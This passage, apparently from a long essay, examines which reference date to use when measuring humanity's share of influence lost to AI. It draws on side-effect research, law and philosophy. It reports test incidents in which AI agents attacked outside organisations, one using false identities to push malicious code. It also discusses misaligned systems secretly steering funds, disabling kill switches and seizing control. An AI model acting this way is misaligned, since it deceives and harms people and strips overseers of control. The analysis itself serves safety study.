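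A cap also removes some of the freedom that made a rolling baseline attractive. If people knowingly give away 8 per cent of humanity's share, a limit of 10 per cent leaves room for only about 2 per cent more. Once that is used up, somebody would have to turn away willing donors or decide which transfers should count.

The monthly figures are still useful, because anyone with a complete record can multiply the retention rates to work out the loss since any earlier month. The danger is in acting on the latest figure alone.

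### Baselines for AI side effects

Researchers who train AI agents have faced a similar choice on a much smaller scale. They want an agent to do its job without side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way. One method is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, and this requires a baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they first released in 2018 under a different title:

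- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced this version.

Their penalty grows as the agent makes situations harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. They tested it in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. In one, the quickest route to the goal permanently pushes a box into a corner, which is an ordinary side effect. The other two were designed to expose bad baselines.

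In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would change that state. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

In the vase gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Agents with the inaction baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had done nothing. This behavior is called offsetting, and agents with the stepwise inaction baseline did not do this.

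The sushi case carries over quite well to shares of influence. An AI instructed to keep humanity's share at 100 per cent would have to stop the woman from leaving her estate to another AI, even though the choice is hers. With a rolling baseline, it could let her go ahead. Offsetting carries over less well, because a shortfall includes only losses, so an AI that had won influence back for humans would have no reason to give it away.

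The stepwise baseline also has weaknesses, which matter more for shares. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. The vase is still whole in the step when the agent lets go, and just before it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Breaking the vase is therefore not attributed to the agent at any step. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more, and compare those futures.

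A government could sign an irrevocable contract that gives AI systems control of its power grid in five years. A monthly record of who controls what would show no change until the handover, by which time the handover would be the default. In principle, *h*(*t*) falls on the day of signing, because it measures influence over the long-run future. Figures such as AI's share of economic output would not show this drop.

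Krakovna also gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it shuts the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Similarly, a rolling baseline gives nobody a reason to win back influence lost last month.

Later work used both fixed and continuously updated baselines. In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to do other tasks later, but only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default policy from the start. This avoided interference in their gridworlds but required a fixed starting point. The same year, Turner and colleagues kept the stepwise comparison and tested it in SafeLife, a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life,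 where their agents completed tasks with fewer side effects.

The comparison between side-effect penalties and shares of influence has limits. A side-effect penalty is part of what the agent learns to optimise, and the penalties from all its steps add up. An agent that did a little damage in each of 36 steps would be penalised 36 times. With a rolling baseline for shares, losses are not added up unless somebody keeps a running total, so small monthly losses can accumulate unnoticed.

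Krakovna's agents can also do nothing simply by staying put, an option with no obvious equivalent for an AI developer. Influence over the future shifts through the choices of billions of people and many AI systems, and a developer that stops releasing models changes the shares just as surely as one that continues. Comparing against a world in which AI never gained influence might remove the need for a reference date, but somebody would first have to work out what that world would be like.

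## Influence already ceded to AI developers and misaligned systems

Influence has already begun to pass from its earlier human holders to AI developers and AI systems, and the three baselines treat some of these transfers very differently. AI developers gain influence by selling their products. People delegate decisions to AI systems while keeping the power to take them back, and they may also give an AI resources permanently. An AI may take influence by deceit or force. It may also hold influence that everybody still counts as human, in which case the baseline share is wrong from the start. All of this counts as ceded influence, but not all of it reduces humanity's share.

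### Developers' wealth and power

When a customer pays a developer for an AI service, the money goes to other humans. Humanity's share of influence stays the same as long as those humans control what they gain, however rich they become.

Some AI developers became very rich in 2026. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and they closed that day at $97. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) puts the company's market value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. These figures imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the larger one probably includes shares that staff and others have yet to receive. OpenAI is still private, and its latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned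 AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026).

On the larger count, the two companies are together worth $3 trillion, or about $370 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Households worldwide own assets worth several hundred trillion dollars, so $3 trillion is about 1 per cent of the total or less. But market wealth is only a rough guide to influence, as Trammell and Patel's comparison of houses with AI companies suggests.

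Computing power might be a better guide, but its ownership is harder to trace. Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with its partners, about half the company's market value and more than eight times the $107 billion it had just raised. These commitments do not make Anthropic the owner of the machines. Pejic points out that Google, by contrast, owns its chips and data centres as well as its models. Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale, so some of the companies that supply AI developers also own part of one.

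This makes it hard to separate the developers from everybody else. Anthropic sold only 980 million of the 18 billion shares to the public, or about 5 per cent. But the company has since joined a major stock index, so ordinary savers with index funds may own a little of it too. Working out how influence is distributed would therefore mean looking at individuals' holdings rather than companies'.

A baseline for those individual holdings would also depend heavily on its date. Anthropic's share price rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week before 1 December. On the larger share count, that added roughly half a trillion dollars to its owners' holdings without changing humanity's total share of influence.

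### Decisions people can take back

Someone who lets an AI manage their investments has not lost influence if they can dismiss the AI tomorrow. The AI makes the decisions, but what happens to the money still depends on the owner's wishes, so none of the three baselines should show a loss.

However, taking decisions back usually involves some loss. Suppose a company with 2 per cent of all influence lets AI systems run everything, and its staff no longer know how to do the work. If it stopped using the systems, it would lose half its business, so it can be sure of keeping only 1 per cent. Misaligned systems could therefore divert almost a full percentage point to their own ends before the company would do better to stop using them. If there is a one in five chance that the systems are misaligned, the company's expected loss is up to 0.2 points.

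This kind of loss has no single date, because it grows as experienced staff leave and the company becomes more dependent. A baseline from before transformative AI would capture all of it. A deployment baseline would count only dependence that developed after deployment, so of two companies with identical contracts and equal dependence, one could show a loss and the other none. A rolling baseline would show a series of monthly losses, each probably too small to notice.

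It also matters whether an AI obeys the orders its owner actually gives or does what the owner would want after careful thought. The second kind of AI might ignore an order to stop if it predicted that the owner would later regret it. Arguably the owner would still be in control if the prediction was right. But a misaligned system could give the same excuse, and the owner might be unable to tell the difference. It is therefore safer to count influence as revocable only if the system obeys the orders people actually give.

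### Gifts and payments to AI

People may also give resources to an AI on purpose, either to pay it for cooperating or because they think it deserves them.

Making a deal with an AI makes most sense if it wants something its developers can easily give. Suppose training has left an AI wanting high scores from whoever grades its work. Its developers could promise it the top score on every task, provided they do not catch it undermining them. The AI would then have little reason to deceive them for a score, and it might work more honestly on tasks that people cannot easily check. The AI cannot use a score for anything else, so a score is not flexible influence, and humanity's share would not fall. Paying the AI in money or company stock would reduce that share.

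The developers' promise of guaranteed scores has to be credible. Roughly speaking, an AI that wants only scores will try to seize control if it thinks it is more likely to succeed than its developers are to keep their word. It may doubt them, since developers have a lot of control over what an AI believes. If it were almost certain of success, no promise might deter it. An AI with guaranteed scores may also put in less effort, or it may have a weaker, hidden wish for power that could take over once its wish for scores was satisfied.

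An AI that wants as much influence as possible is much harder to bargain with. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of seizing everything and will otherwise end up with nothing. It will not give up that chance for less than 5 per cent of all influence. If humans concede this share, they keep 95 per cent, which is what they could expect if they conceded nothing and took the risk. Conceding it is worthwhile only if a conflict would destroy something or if humans would rather not gamble.

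If an AI would settle for 0.1 per cent of influence, humans keep 99.9 per cent instead of an expected 95. Measured from any date before the deal, humanity has lost 0.1 percentage points, even though the deal raised its expected share by 4.9 points. A shortfall therefore doesn't always mean that people made a mistake.

Moral concern could justify ceding more influence to AI systems. If they have interests that matter, it may be fair to let them own property and hold legal rights. People already accept that part of the future will be controlled by their children, who may not share their values. These rights may also be prudent, because an AI that can earn what it wants has less reason to steal it, and trade with AI systems could make humans richer.

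The main objection is that humanity's share can shrink even as people get richer. AI systems can also multiply far faster than people can. If every person and every AI received an equal claim, and AI systems outnumbered people ten to one, humans would have about 9 per cent of the total. A limit on the number of claims would prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it. If a recipient turned out to be misaligned, people might be unable to take back what they had given it.

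In the 2019 discussion of his essay, Christiano worried particularly that people would give resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed sensible at the time. He thought this probably belonged on his list of ways strategy-stealing could fail, and he contrasted it with simply dropping out of the competition for long-run influence.

In his example, humans have 99 units of resources and a misaligned AI has 1. If people with 10 units drop out of the competition, the AI's share rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, or 1 of the remaining 90 units. If they give those 10 units to the AI instead, its share rises to 11 per cent.

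Aligned AI assistants might not prevent such gifts. An assistant that respects its owner's decisions would carry out a foolish one, and refusing would take the decision away from the owner. Christiano thinks an aligned AI should serve what its owner would want on reflection, which would normally include staying in control of their resources. Such an assistant might stop many foolish gifts, but only if people let it overrule what they currently want.

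### Deceit and force

Several AI agents took unauthorised action against outside organisations in 2026, all during tests. The best documented case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July. In ten of them, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

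Nearly all of this behaviour came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of that model's 43 runs. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for the underlying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

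OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other incidents over the summer, in which their models broke into outside systems during tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic's tests had accidentally been connected to the internet and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

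*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, so some legal experts doubt that it covers accidents during internal tests.

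These incidents gave AI systems almost no lasting influence, too little to show up in any realistic measure of humanity's share. In AISI's case, the agents were trying to complete the exercise, so success would have given them a solution to it, not lasting influence. The closest they came to a lasting gain was a collection of accounts and files that one agent left online and later agents found and used. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

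But the incidents do show how long a larger theft might go unnoticed. The unauthorised activity in AISI's tests began on 25 July. Its security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

Anthropic took much longer to find one of its own cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company reported three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in August that dated from January. A monthly rolling baseline would have updated about seven times by then. If the agent had gained anything lasting in January, the baseline would have included it long before anyone knew. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a baseline fixed at the model's general release would probably have come too late as well.

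A baseline from before transformative AI would count any influence stolen since then as a loss, no matter when the theft was discovered. But it would not distinguish stolen influence from influence that people gave away voluntarily.

### Influence that only looks human

A misaligned system could also hold influence without anyone finding out. The managers of an investment fund might believe that their AI follows instructions when it is steering the fund towards its own goals. Ownership records would still count the fund's wealth as human.

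Let *u*(*t*) be the share of influence that looks human at time *t* but really serves misaligned systems. The recorded human share is then *h*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), and the recorded loss since the reference date *T* is

[*h*(*T*) + *u*(*T*)] − [*h*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)] = [*h*(*T*) − *h*(*t*)] − [*u*(*t*) − *u*(*T*)]

The first bracket on the right is the true loss, and the second is the growth in hidden influence. If hidden influence stays the same, the two errors cancel out and the recorded loss is correct. If it grows, the recorded loss is too low by the amount of the growth.

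In the invented example, suppose that 1 of the misaligned systems' 5 points of influence is hidden at deployment, and 4 of their 20 points are hidden at crystallisation. The recorded human share falls from 96 per cent to 84, a loss of 12 points, while the true share falls from 95 to 80, a loss of 15. If investigators then expose all the hidden influence but nobody corrects the deployment figure, the human share appears to fall from 96 to 80, a loss of 16 points.

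A baseline from before transformative AI avoids half of this problem. No AI held any influence then, so *u*(*T*) is zero and only the later figure can be wrong. A rolling baseline is especially misleading when hidden influence comes to light. It shows a sudden loss in the month of the discovery, although the real loss may have happened over many years, so someone looking for the cause would look in the wrong month.

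People can correct an old baseline if they have kept enough evidence. Anthropic found the January incident because it still had the transcripts. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incidents of similar severity. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins, which leave traces such as web addresses, but an AI that slightly biases its advice to a fund manager leaves no comparable trace.

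Asking the AI may not help much either, since what Mythos 5 said about attacking differed from what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models' invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder. A careful record of humanity's share at deployment would therefore give a range, with a lower end that allows for influence that only appears to be human.

### Whose influence a company holds

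It can be unclear whether any human holds a company's influence. Suppose a company's three directors agree to release an AI model only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and they vote on each condition separately. One director thinks the model is unsafe, another thinks it is illegal and the third thinks it will lose money, but each believes it meets the other two conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model even though all three directors think it should not.

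The company has acted against the judgement of everyone in charge of it. Its influence still belongs to someone, because the directors can meet again, notice what has happened and change the procedure. A reasonable test is whether the people involved could redirect the company if they agreed to. By this test, most companies and governments count as human holders of influence, even when they do things that none of their members want.

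A company that depends on AI for nearly all its work might fail the test. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal name as "Anthropic, PBC". A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. The law can settle which people have a say and what they must consider, but it cannot guarantee that the company's AI systems will follow their decisions. If everyone at such a company agreed on a change and its AI systems did not carry it out, the company's influence would belong to the systems, or perhaps to nobody if the systems had no common goal.

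Humanity would lose influence of this last kind without any AI gaining it. Anyone measuring humanity's share also needs to apply the same test at every date, because counting an institution that nobody controls as human in 1950 but not in 2040 would make a change of definition look like a loss of influence.

### The invented example by kind of transfer

The table breaks down the totals in the invented example. By deployment, people have knowingly given misaligned systems 2 points, and the systems have taken another 3 by deceit, 1 of which remains hidden. Each of these amounts quadruples by crystallisation. Humans have also delegated decisions over 10 points of influence, which they can still take back without giving anything up. The losses are actual losses of humanity's share, detected or not. The last column gives the loss in the step to deployment, in the step to crystallisation and in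 any later step.

| Influence | At deployment, at crystallisation | Loss since before transformative AI | Loss since deployment | Loss at each step with a rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by AI developers | 20, 40 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Delegated but revocable | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Given to AI on purpose | 2, 8 | 8 | 6 | 2, 6, 0 |
| Taken by deceit or force, and detected | 2, 8 | 8 | 6 | 2, 6, 0 |
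| Apparently human but hidden | 1, 4 | 4 | 3 | 1, 3, 0 |
| **Total loss to humanity** | | **20** | **15** | **5, 15, 0** |

The developers' gains do not appear as a loss, although they account for 39 of the 59 points that everybody else loses overall and 20 of the 35 lost since deployment.

Gifts and detected thefts have identical rows because none of the baselines depends on how an AI got its influence. People agreed to give away 2 points, but the gift grew to 8, and the other 6 came at the expense of humans who may have had no part in the gift. If strategy-stealing worked, the recipient's expected share would have stayed at 2. Someone who thinks the original gift was legitimate could therefore still count the later growth as a loss, as a deployment baseline does.

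### Restoring an earlier share

People who had lost influence might want it back. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort proposals for sharing the gains from AGI by how much control over capital each would give people. From least to most control, they are:

- **Philanthropy:** the owners of the robots choose to give everybody else money each year.
- **Universal basic income:** the government pays everyone cash.
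- **Sovereign wealth fund:** the government owns capital and pays out the dividends.
- **Universal basic capital:** the government gives each person capital of their own, such as shares in AI companies, perhaps with limits on selling it.
- **Universal basic capital with kill switches:** people also receive devices that let them direct, shut down or even destroy the machines they own.

Control matters here because cash may add little to a person's long-run influence. Someone who spends a basic income on living well has no more say over the distant future than before. They could buy shares instead, but Trammell and Ho note that many people might save too little or invest badly.

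A basic income also leaves people dependent on the state, a danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people. Owning capital would still be more secure, because shareholders can vote on how a company behaves and receive dividends even if it moves abroad. Kill switches would go further by letting people shut down machines, much as workers can go on strike, although Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building a means of destruction into vital equipment could be immensely risky.

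None of these proposals depends on a reference date in the past. Universal payments go to everyone, whatever they held before AI, so they move people's shares closer together instead of restoring an earlier distribution. A basic income needs no date, since the government can pay a percentage of each year's output to whoever is alive. Annual philanthropy and a wealth fund's dividends don't need one either, although the fund has to acquire its capital at some point.

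Universal basic capital needs a date because someone has to choose the day people receive their assets. That day determines who is eligible and what the assets are worth. Anyone born after that day would get nothing unless the government repeated the grant for newborns. Kill switches add a deadline because people would have to install them while they still controlled the machines.

A past date is needed only if the aim is to restore the shares people held then, which may be impossible in the invented example. At crystallisation, AI developers have 40 per cent of influence and everybody else has 40. If the developers gave up everything they had gained since deployment, everybody else would have 60 per cent, 15 points less than they had at deployment. Taking those 15 points from the developers as well would leave them with 5 per cent, a quarter of what they had at deployment. Redistributing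 influence among humans could not restore the 99 per cent that everybody else held before transformative AI, because all humans together now have only 80.

A government could instead aim to restore the split between developers and everybody else at deployment, when developers held 20 of humanity's 95 points. Applying that split to humanity's current 80 points would give developers about 17 and everybody else about 63. Misaligned systems would keep their 20.

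Taking influence back from misaligned systems is a different problem from redistributing it among people. Trammell and Ho set aside how governments would raise the money for their proposals. A government can tax people and companies because they obey the law or because it can force them to, but a misaligned system might not obey, and the government might be unable to force it. Kill switches could work against a system that ignored the courts, but a system that knew about them would have a reason to disable them before they were used. If it already controlled machines without kill switches, people would have to regain control of those machines before installing any.

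## Whether any reference date is more than a convention

Anyone who wants to restore humanity's earlier share of influence, or measure how much of it has been lost, has to choose a date and defend it. People who had more influence at another time will argue for that time instead. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a practice that people follow because others do, though another would have worked as well if everyone had followed it, such as driving on the right. If reference dates are conventions in this sense, nobody can be wrong about which one to use.

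One argument for that conclusion has two premises and a short step from them:

1. A good reason for choosing a date has to be a feature that nearby dates lack.
2. The features that could matter here either change gradually, so that nearby dates have them almost as much, or matter only to someone who already has a view about who is entitled to what.
3. Someone who has such a view can appeal to it directly, and the date adds nothing. So there is no good reason for choosing any date.

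### Four candidate dates

If the baseline is the share humans hold at the last moment when strategy-stealing still works, it is the last share they could have expected to keep by their own efforts. But strategy-stealing is likely to fail gradually, so the date would depend on the threshold chosen for failure. Suppose humans have 95 per cent of influence and AI systems' holdings at first grow as fast as theirs, but the systems' advantage in annual growth then widens by half a percentage point every year. If strategy-stealing counts as having failed once the advantage reaches half a point, it fails after one year; if the threshold is 2 points, it fails after four.

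We can't tell from the growth rates who is right, but the choice of date hardly changes the result. Humans hold 94.99 per cent of influence at the earlier date and 94.81 per cent at the later one. After forty years they hold about 26 per cent, a loss of about 69 points from either date.

Taylor's theorem provides a sharper boundary, because its guarantee no longer holds once humans have less than half of all influence. However, this boundary is a share of influence rather than a date. If the baseline were measured when humans reached that boundary, it would always be 50 per cent, and humans who started with 95 per cent could lose 45 percentage points before anyone recorded a loss.

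Crystallisation is distinctive because shares last from then on, but it too may be gradual. Suppose humanity's share falls by 1 point a year at first and the rate of decline halves every five years. Someone who dates crystallisation to when the decline slows to 0.1 points a year will choose a date about 17 years earlier than someone who waits for 0.01, though the shares at those dates differ by only 0.65 points. The more serious problem is that permanence is a reason to care about the share humans hold at crystallisation but has no bearing on the share they ought to have, since a stolen share can also be permanent.

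A third candidate is the last moment when people understood AI systems well enough to give informed consent to what they were handing over. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes how that understanding might fade. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well. But AI could take over the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it, and the systems may think much faster than people and know far more about those fields. People would presumably lose that understanding at different times in finance, medicine and war.

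Consent to a transfer also matters only if the giver had a right to what they gave. Someone who knowingly hands over a stolen car does not make the recipient its owner. So anyone who appeals to consent needs a view about which earlier holdings were legitimate. With that view, they could examine each transfer separately, as Nozick's theory would require, and would not need a reference date.

The fourth candidate, a date that no one could exploit, fits the argument less well. As with the control dates for fisheries, dates are safe until the authority announces its rule, so the boundary is sharp, although rumours can blur it. The reason for this boundary, preventing a race, also does not depend on who deserves what. But all the earlier dates are equally safe, so this reason sets only a latest acceptable date.

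A reason of that sort can still be a good one, so it seems too strict to require a feature that nearby dates lack. Little changes for people on their eighteenth birthday, yet a country has good reasons to set the voting age near 18 rather than at 5 or 50. The argument that the date is arbitrary goes from "this date is no better than the day after" to "this date is no better than any other". Philosophers call this a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, even though taking every grain does not. If humanity's share fell evenly from 95 to 80 per cent over ten years, moving the reference date by a day would change the baseline by about 0.004 points, while moving it by ten years would change it by 15.

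### Existing holdings as a neutral starting point

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that starting from what everyone has now is a choice like any other, even though it may seem to avoid the problem by taking nothing away from anybody. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. In Sunstein's view, as Bernstein summarises it in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), the justices mistakenly treated the market under judge-made common law as part of nature instead of something that law had created. They then used it as the baseline for judging what governments did, so laws that redistributed wealth looked like unconstitutional interference.

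But common-law rules determined who owned the bakery and which agreements the courts would enforce. The law had therefore helped produce bakers' long hours before any legislature limited them, and leaving those hours alone was also a decision.

Humanity's share at deployment would also depend on law. In the invented example, people have knowingly given misaligned systems 2 points by then. If the law had made such gifts void, humans would have held 97 per cent at deployment, not 95. A government that took back the 2 points afterwards would seem to be interfering with existing holdings, whereas banning the gifts in advance would only have raised the baseline. A rolling baseline takes existing holdings for granted more than any other, because it does so at every step.

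Bernstein thinks Sunstein got the history wrong. He denies that the Court regarded the common law as natural, that it was trying to preserve a "natural" distribution of wealth, and that it abandoned *Lochner* because it came to see the problem with its baseline. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, grants that his article was not a work of legal history, but maintains that the Court's use of common-law baselines was closely connected to its narrow view of the police power, a state's general power to regulate. If law helped produce a distribution, someone who wants to measure from it needs a reason besides the fact that it exists, and this point does not depend on what judges believed in 1905.

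Sunstein gives reasons of this kind himself. *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett's 1994 review of Sunstein's *The Partial Constitution*, points out that the book rejects the status quo as a baseline and then eloquently defends private property. Secure holdings let people plan and invest, and they give citizens some independence from the state. Bennett also notes that Sunstein recommends much more regulation for broadcasters than for newspapers, as existing law did. Replacing the status quo with "reason" makes the starting point irrelevant only if reason supports a single answer, and Bennett doubts that it does.

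Both of Sunstein's reasons apply to shares of influence. People's need to plan favours a fairly recent date, because nobody in 2040 will have arranged their life around what people held in 1990. Independence favours an earlier date, because people who depend on systems they cannot direct have already lost some of their independence. A deployment baseline that treats the misaligned systems' 5 points as settled would therefore protect part of the damage.

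### If a smaller share is bad, is a larger one good?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Under their test, someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would also be bad, needs to explain why it can't be improved. Few values of a continuous quantity are better than all nearby values, and it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

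Someone who thinks it would be bad for humanity's share to fall below 95 per cent can be asked whether a rise above it would be good. Many people who fear losing influence to AI would say yes, which passes the test. But 95 per cent then has no special importance for them. They care about the final share, and they prefer 80 per cent to 70 whatever the baseline. Changing the reference date is like moving the zero on a thermometer, which doesn't change which of two days is hotter.

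The zero may still influence their decisions. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22 per cent did. The first description implies a starting point at which everyone dies, and the second implies one at which nobody does.

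A reference date could have the same effect. Suppose one policy will certainly leave humans with 80 per cent of influence, while another gives them an even chance of 95 or 65 per cent. If the date sets the baseline at 95, the safe policy is a certain loss of 15 points and the gamble might avoid any loss. If it sets the baseline at 65, the safe policy is a certain gain of 15 points and the gamble might bring no gain. The experiment suggests that more people would gamble in the first case, although the policies are the same in both.

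Someone else might think that either a fall or a rise from 95 per cent would be bad. Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test is meant for this position. Suppose humans have 95 units of resources and AI systems have 5. A solar storm then destroys 50 of the human units, which cuts humanity's share to 90 per cent. If restoring the 95 per cent would be good, humans could do it by taking 2.5 units from the AI systems. Years later, people are about to rebuild everything the storm destroyed, which will raise their share to 97.5 per cent. If they should not give anything back to the AI systems to stay at 95, there is a strong prima facie case that 97.5 would have been better than 95 from the beginning.

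The case is not conclusive. A defender of 95 per cent could say that the AI systems' claims matter and that the storm was an emergency. Bostrom and Ord limit their argument to consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons.

A person can also oppose change without thinking the present share ideal, because the change itself may be too disruptive. This is one reason the United States has not adopted the metric system. Suppose humans could win back the last 5 points only through a conflict that destroyed some of everything. If it destroyed 3 per cent, they would end up with 97 units instead of 95, but if it destroyed 6 per cent, they would have 94. Bostrom and Ord warn that the harm done by a transition is easy to exaggerate, because it happens once and the benefits are permanent. After crystallisation the benefits would be permanent, but so would the destruction if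 it wiped out irreplaceable resources.

The reversal test has less force against a baseline from before transformative AI, because humanity's share is then 100 per cent and cannot rise. If a larger share is always better, 100 per cent is the best value because it is the maximum. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

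### The share humans would have had without AI

Another approach is to compare humanity's share with what it would have been without AI. For humanity's total share, this gives the same answer as the pre-AI baseline, because humans would have held 100 per cent whether the imagined history departs from the real one in 1956 or 2022.

For individuals, the date on which the histories divide makes a large difference. If they divide in 2022, the owners of the chip company Nvidia keep whatever they had earned from AI by then, but if the split is in 2010, most of those earnings disappear. A counterfactual baseline for individual shares therefore still needs a date. The inaction baseline for AI agents similarly starts at the moment when the agent could have begun to do nothing.

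Comparing shares can also mislead when the two histories contain different amounts to share. Suppose humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving to settle space without AI, and a 90 per cent chance with it. If humanity would hold all of the settled universe without AI and 80 per cent of it with AI, its expected share is 50 per cent without AI and 72 per cent with it. By that measure AI would be good for humanity, although it would reduce humanity's share of the settled universe by 20 points.

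The choice of comparison is also open to dispute. Nozick's theory of acquisition includes a proviso: a person may take something that nobody owns only if this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed in general use. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects that continued general use is only one of the things that might have happened. He imagines two people, A and B, who both live off the same unowned land. A takes so much of it that B can no longer live off the rest, and then hires B to work there. Cohen uses letters for the amounts of wheat. With illustrative numbers, his cases look like this:

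| What happens to the land | Bushels for A | Bushels for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both go on using it | 10 | 10 |
| A takes it and hires B (what actually happens) | 14 | 11 |
| B takes it, and organises work as well as A does | 11 | 14 |
| B takes it, and organises work better than A does | 15 | 12 |
| B takes it, and cannot organise work | 10 | 10 |

B has 11 bushels instead of 10, so A has met Nozick's condition. Yet B could have had 14 by acting first, and may have held back only out of regard for A. If B is the better organiser, both are worse off than they might have been, and A is still allowed to keep B out. Even if A contributed nothing and B worked out how to divide the labour, A could still give B 11 bushels and keep the rest.

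The last row is the only one in which B gains nothing from having acted first. Cohen replies that even there, A's act is justified only if nobody owned the land to begin with. If A and B owned it jointly, B could refuse to let A take it and bargain for more than 11 bushels. The baseline therefore depends on a view about original ownership, much as we would expect from the argument for arbitrariness.

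An AI developer who tells critics that everybody is richer than they would have been without AI is making Nozick's comparison. The critics could reply that more careful developers, or an internationally owned project, might have done better for them. In the invented example, suppose that longer testing would have limited misaligned systems to 8 per cent of influence at crystallisation, leaving humans with 92 per cent. Humans' actual share of 80 per cent is 12 points below that, and 20 points below the 100 per cent they would have held without AI.

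Testing an economic system against every reasonable alternative does not work either. Cohen concludes that almost no system could pass, because somebody would always have done better under another one. He thinks it reasonable to exclude some alternatives, such as one in which everybody is a slave of the tallest person, but many remain.

A narrower question can determine both the comparison and the reference date. To judge whether a developer reduced humanity's influence by skipping a safety test, we should compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had run the test. The two histories diverge on the day the developer decided to skip it, so that day is the reference date. AI as a whole has no such day, because nobody ever decided whether the world would have it.

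### Equal shares

A rule that everyone should have an equal share of influence does not depend on how much anyone held in the past. It is openly a view about entitlement, so it avoids the complaint that choosing a date hides such a view. It also has a good answer to the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord note that if a person is at the average level of welfare, raising or lowering their welfare makes society less equal. Likewise, an equal share of influence is better, as far as equality goes, than a larger or smaller one.

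Dividing influence by population requires counting people on some date. A single count leaves out anyone born later, while repeated counts let a group enlarge its share by growing. A group with 10 per cent of the population that doubled every thirty years, while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, would have about 47 per cent after ninety years. That is slow enough for people to notice and discuss. A group of uploads could do the same in an afternoon by copying themselves. Counting only those who existed on a past date would prevent this.

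Equal shares also do not stay equal on their own. Cohen argues that if people received equal amounts of land and machinery and could use them as they liked, differences in talent, luck, patience and willingness to take risks would produce large inequalities. A baseline of equal shares therefore still leaves the choice of date open, since people can measure from the day of the division or keep redividing.

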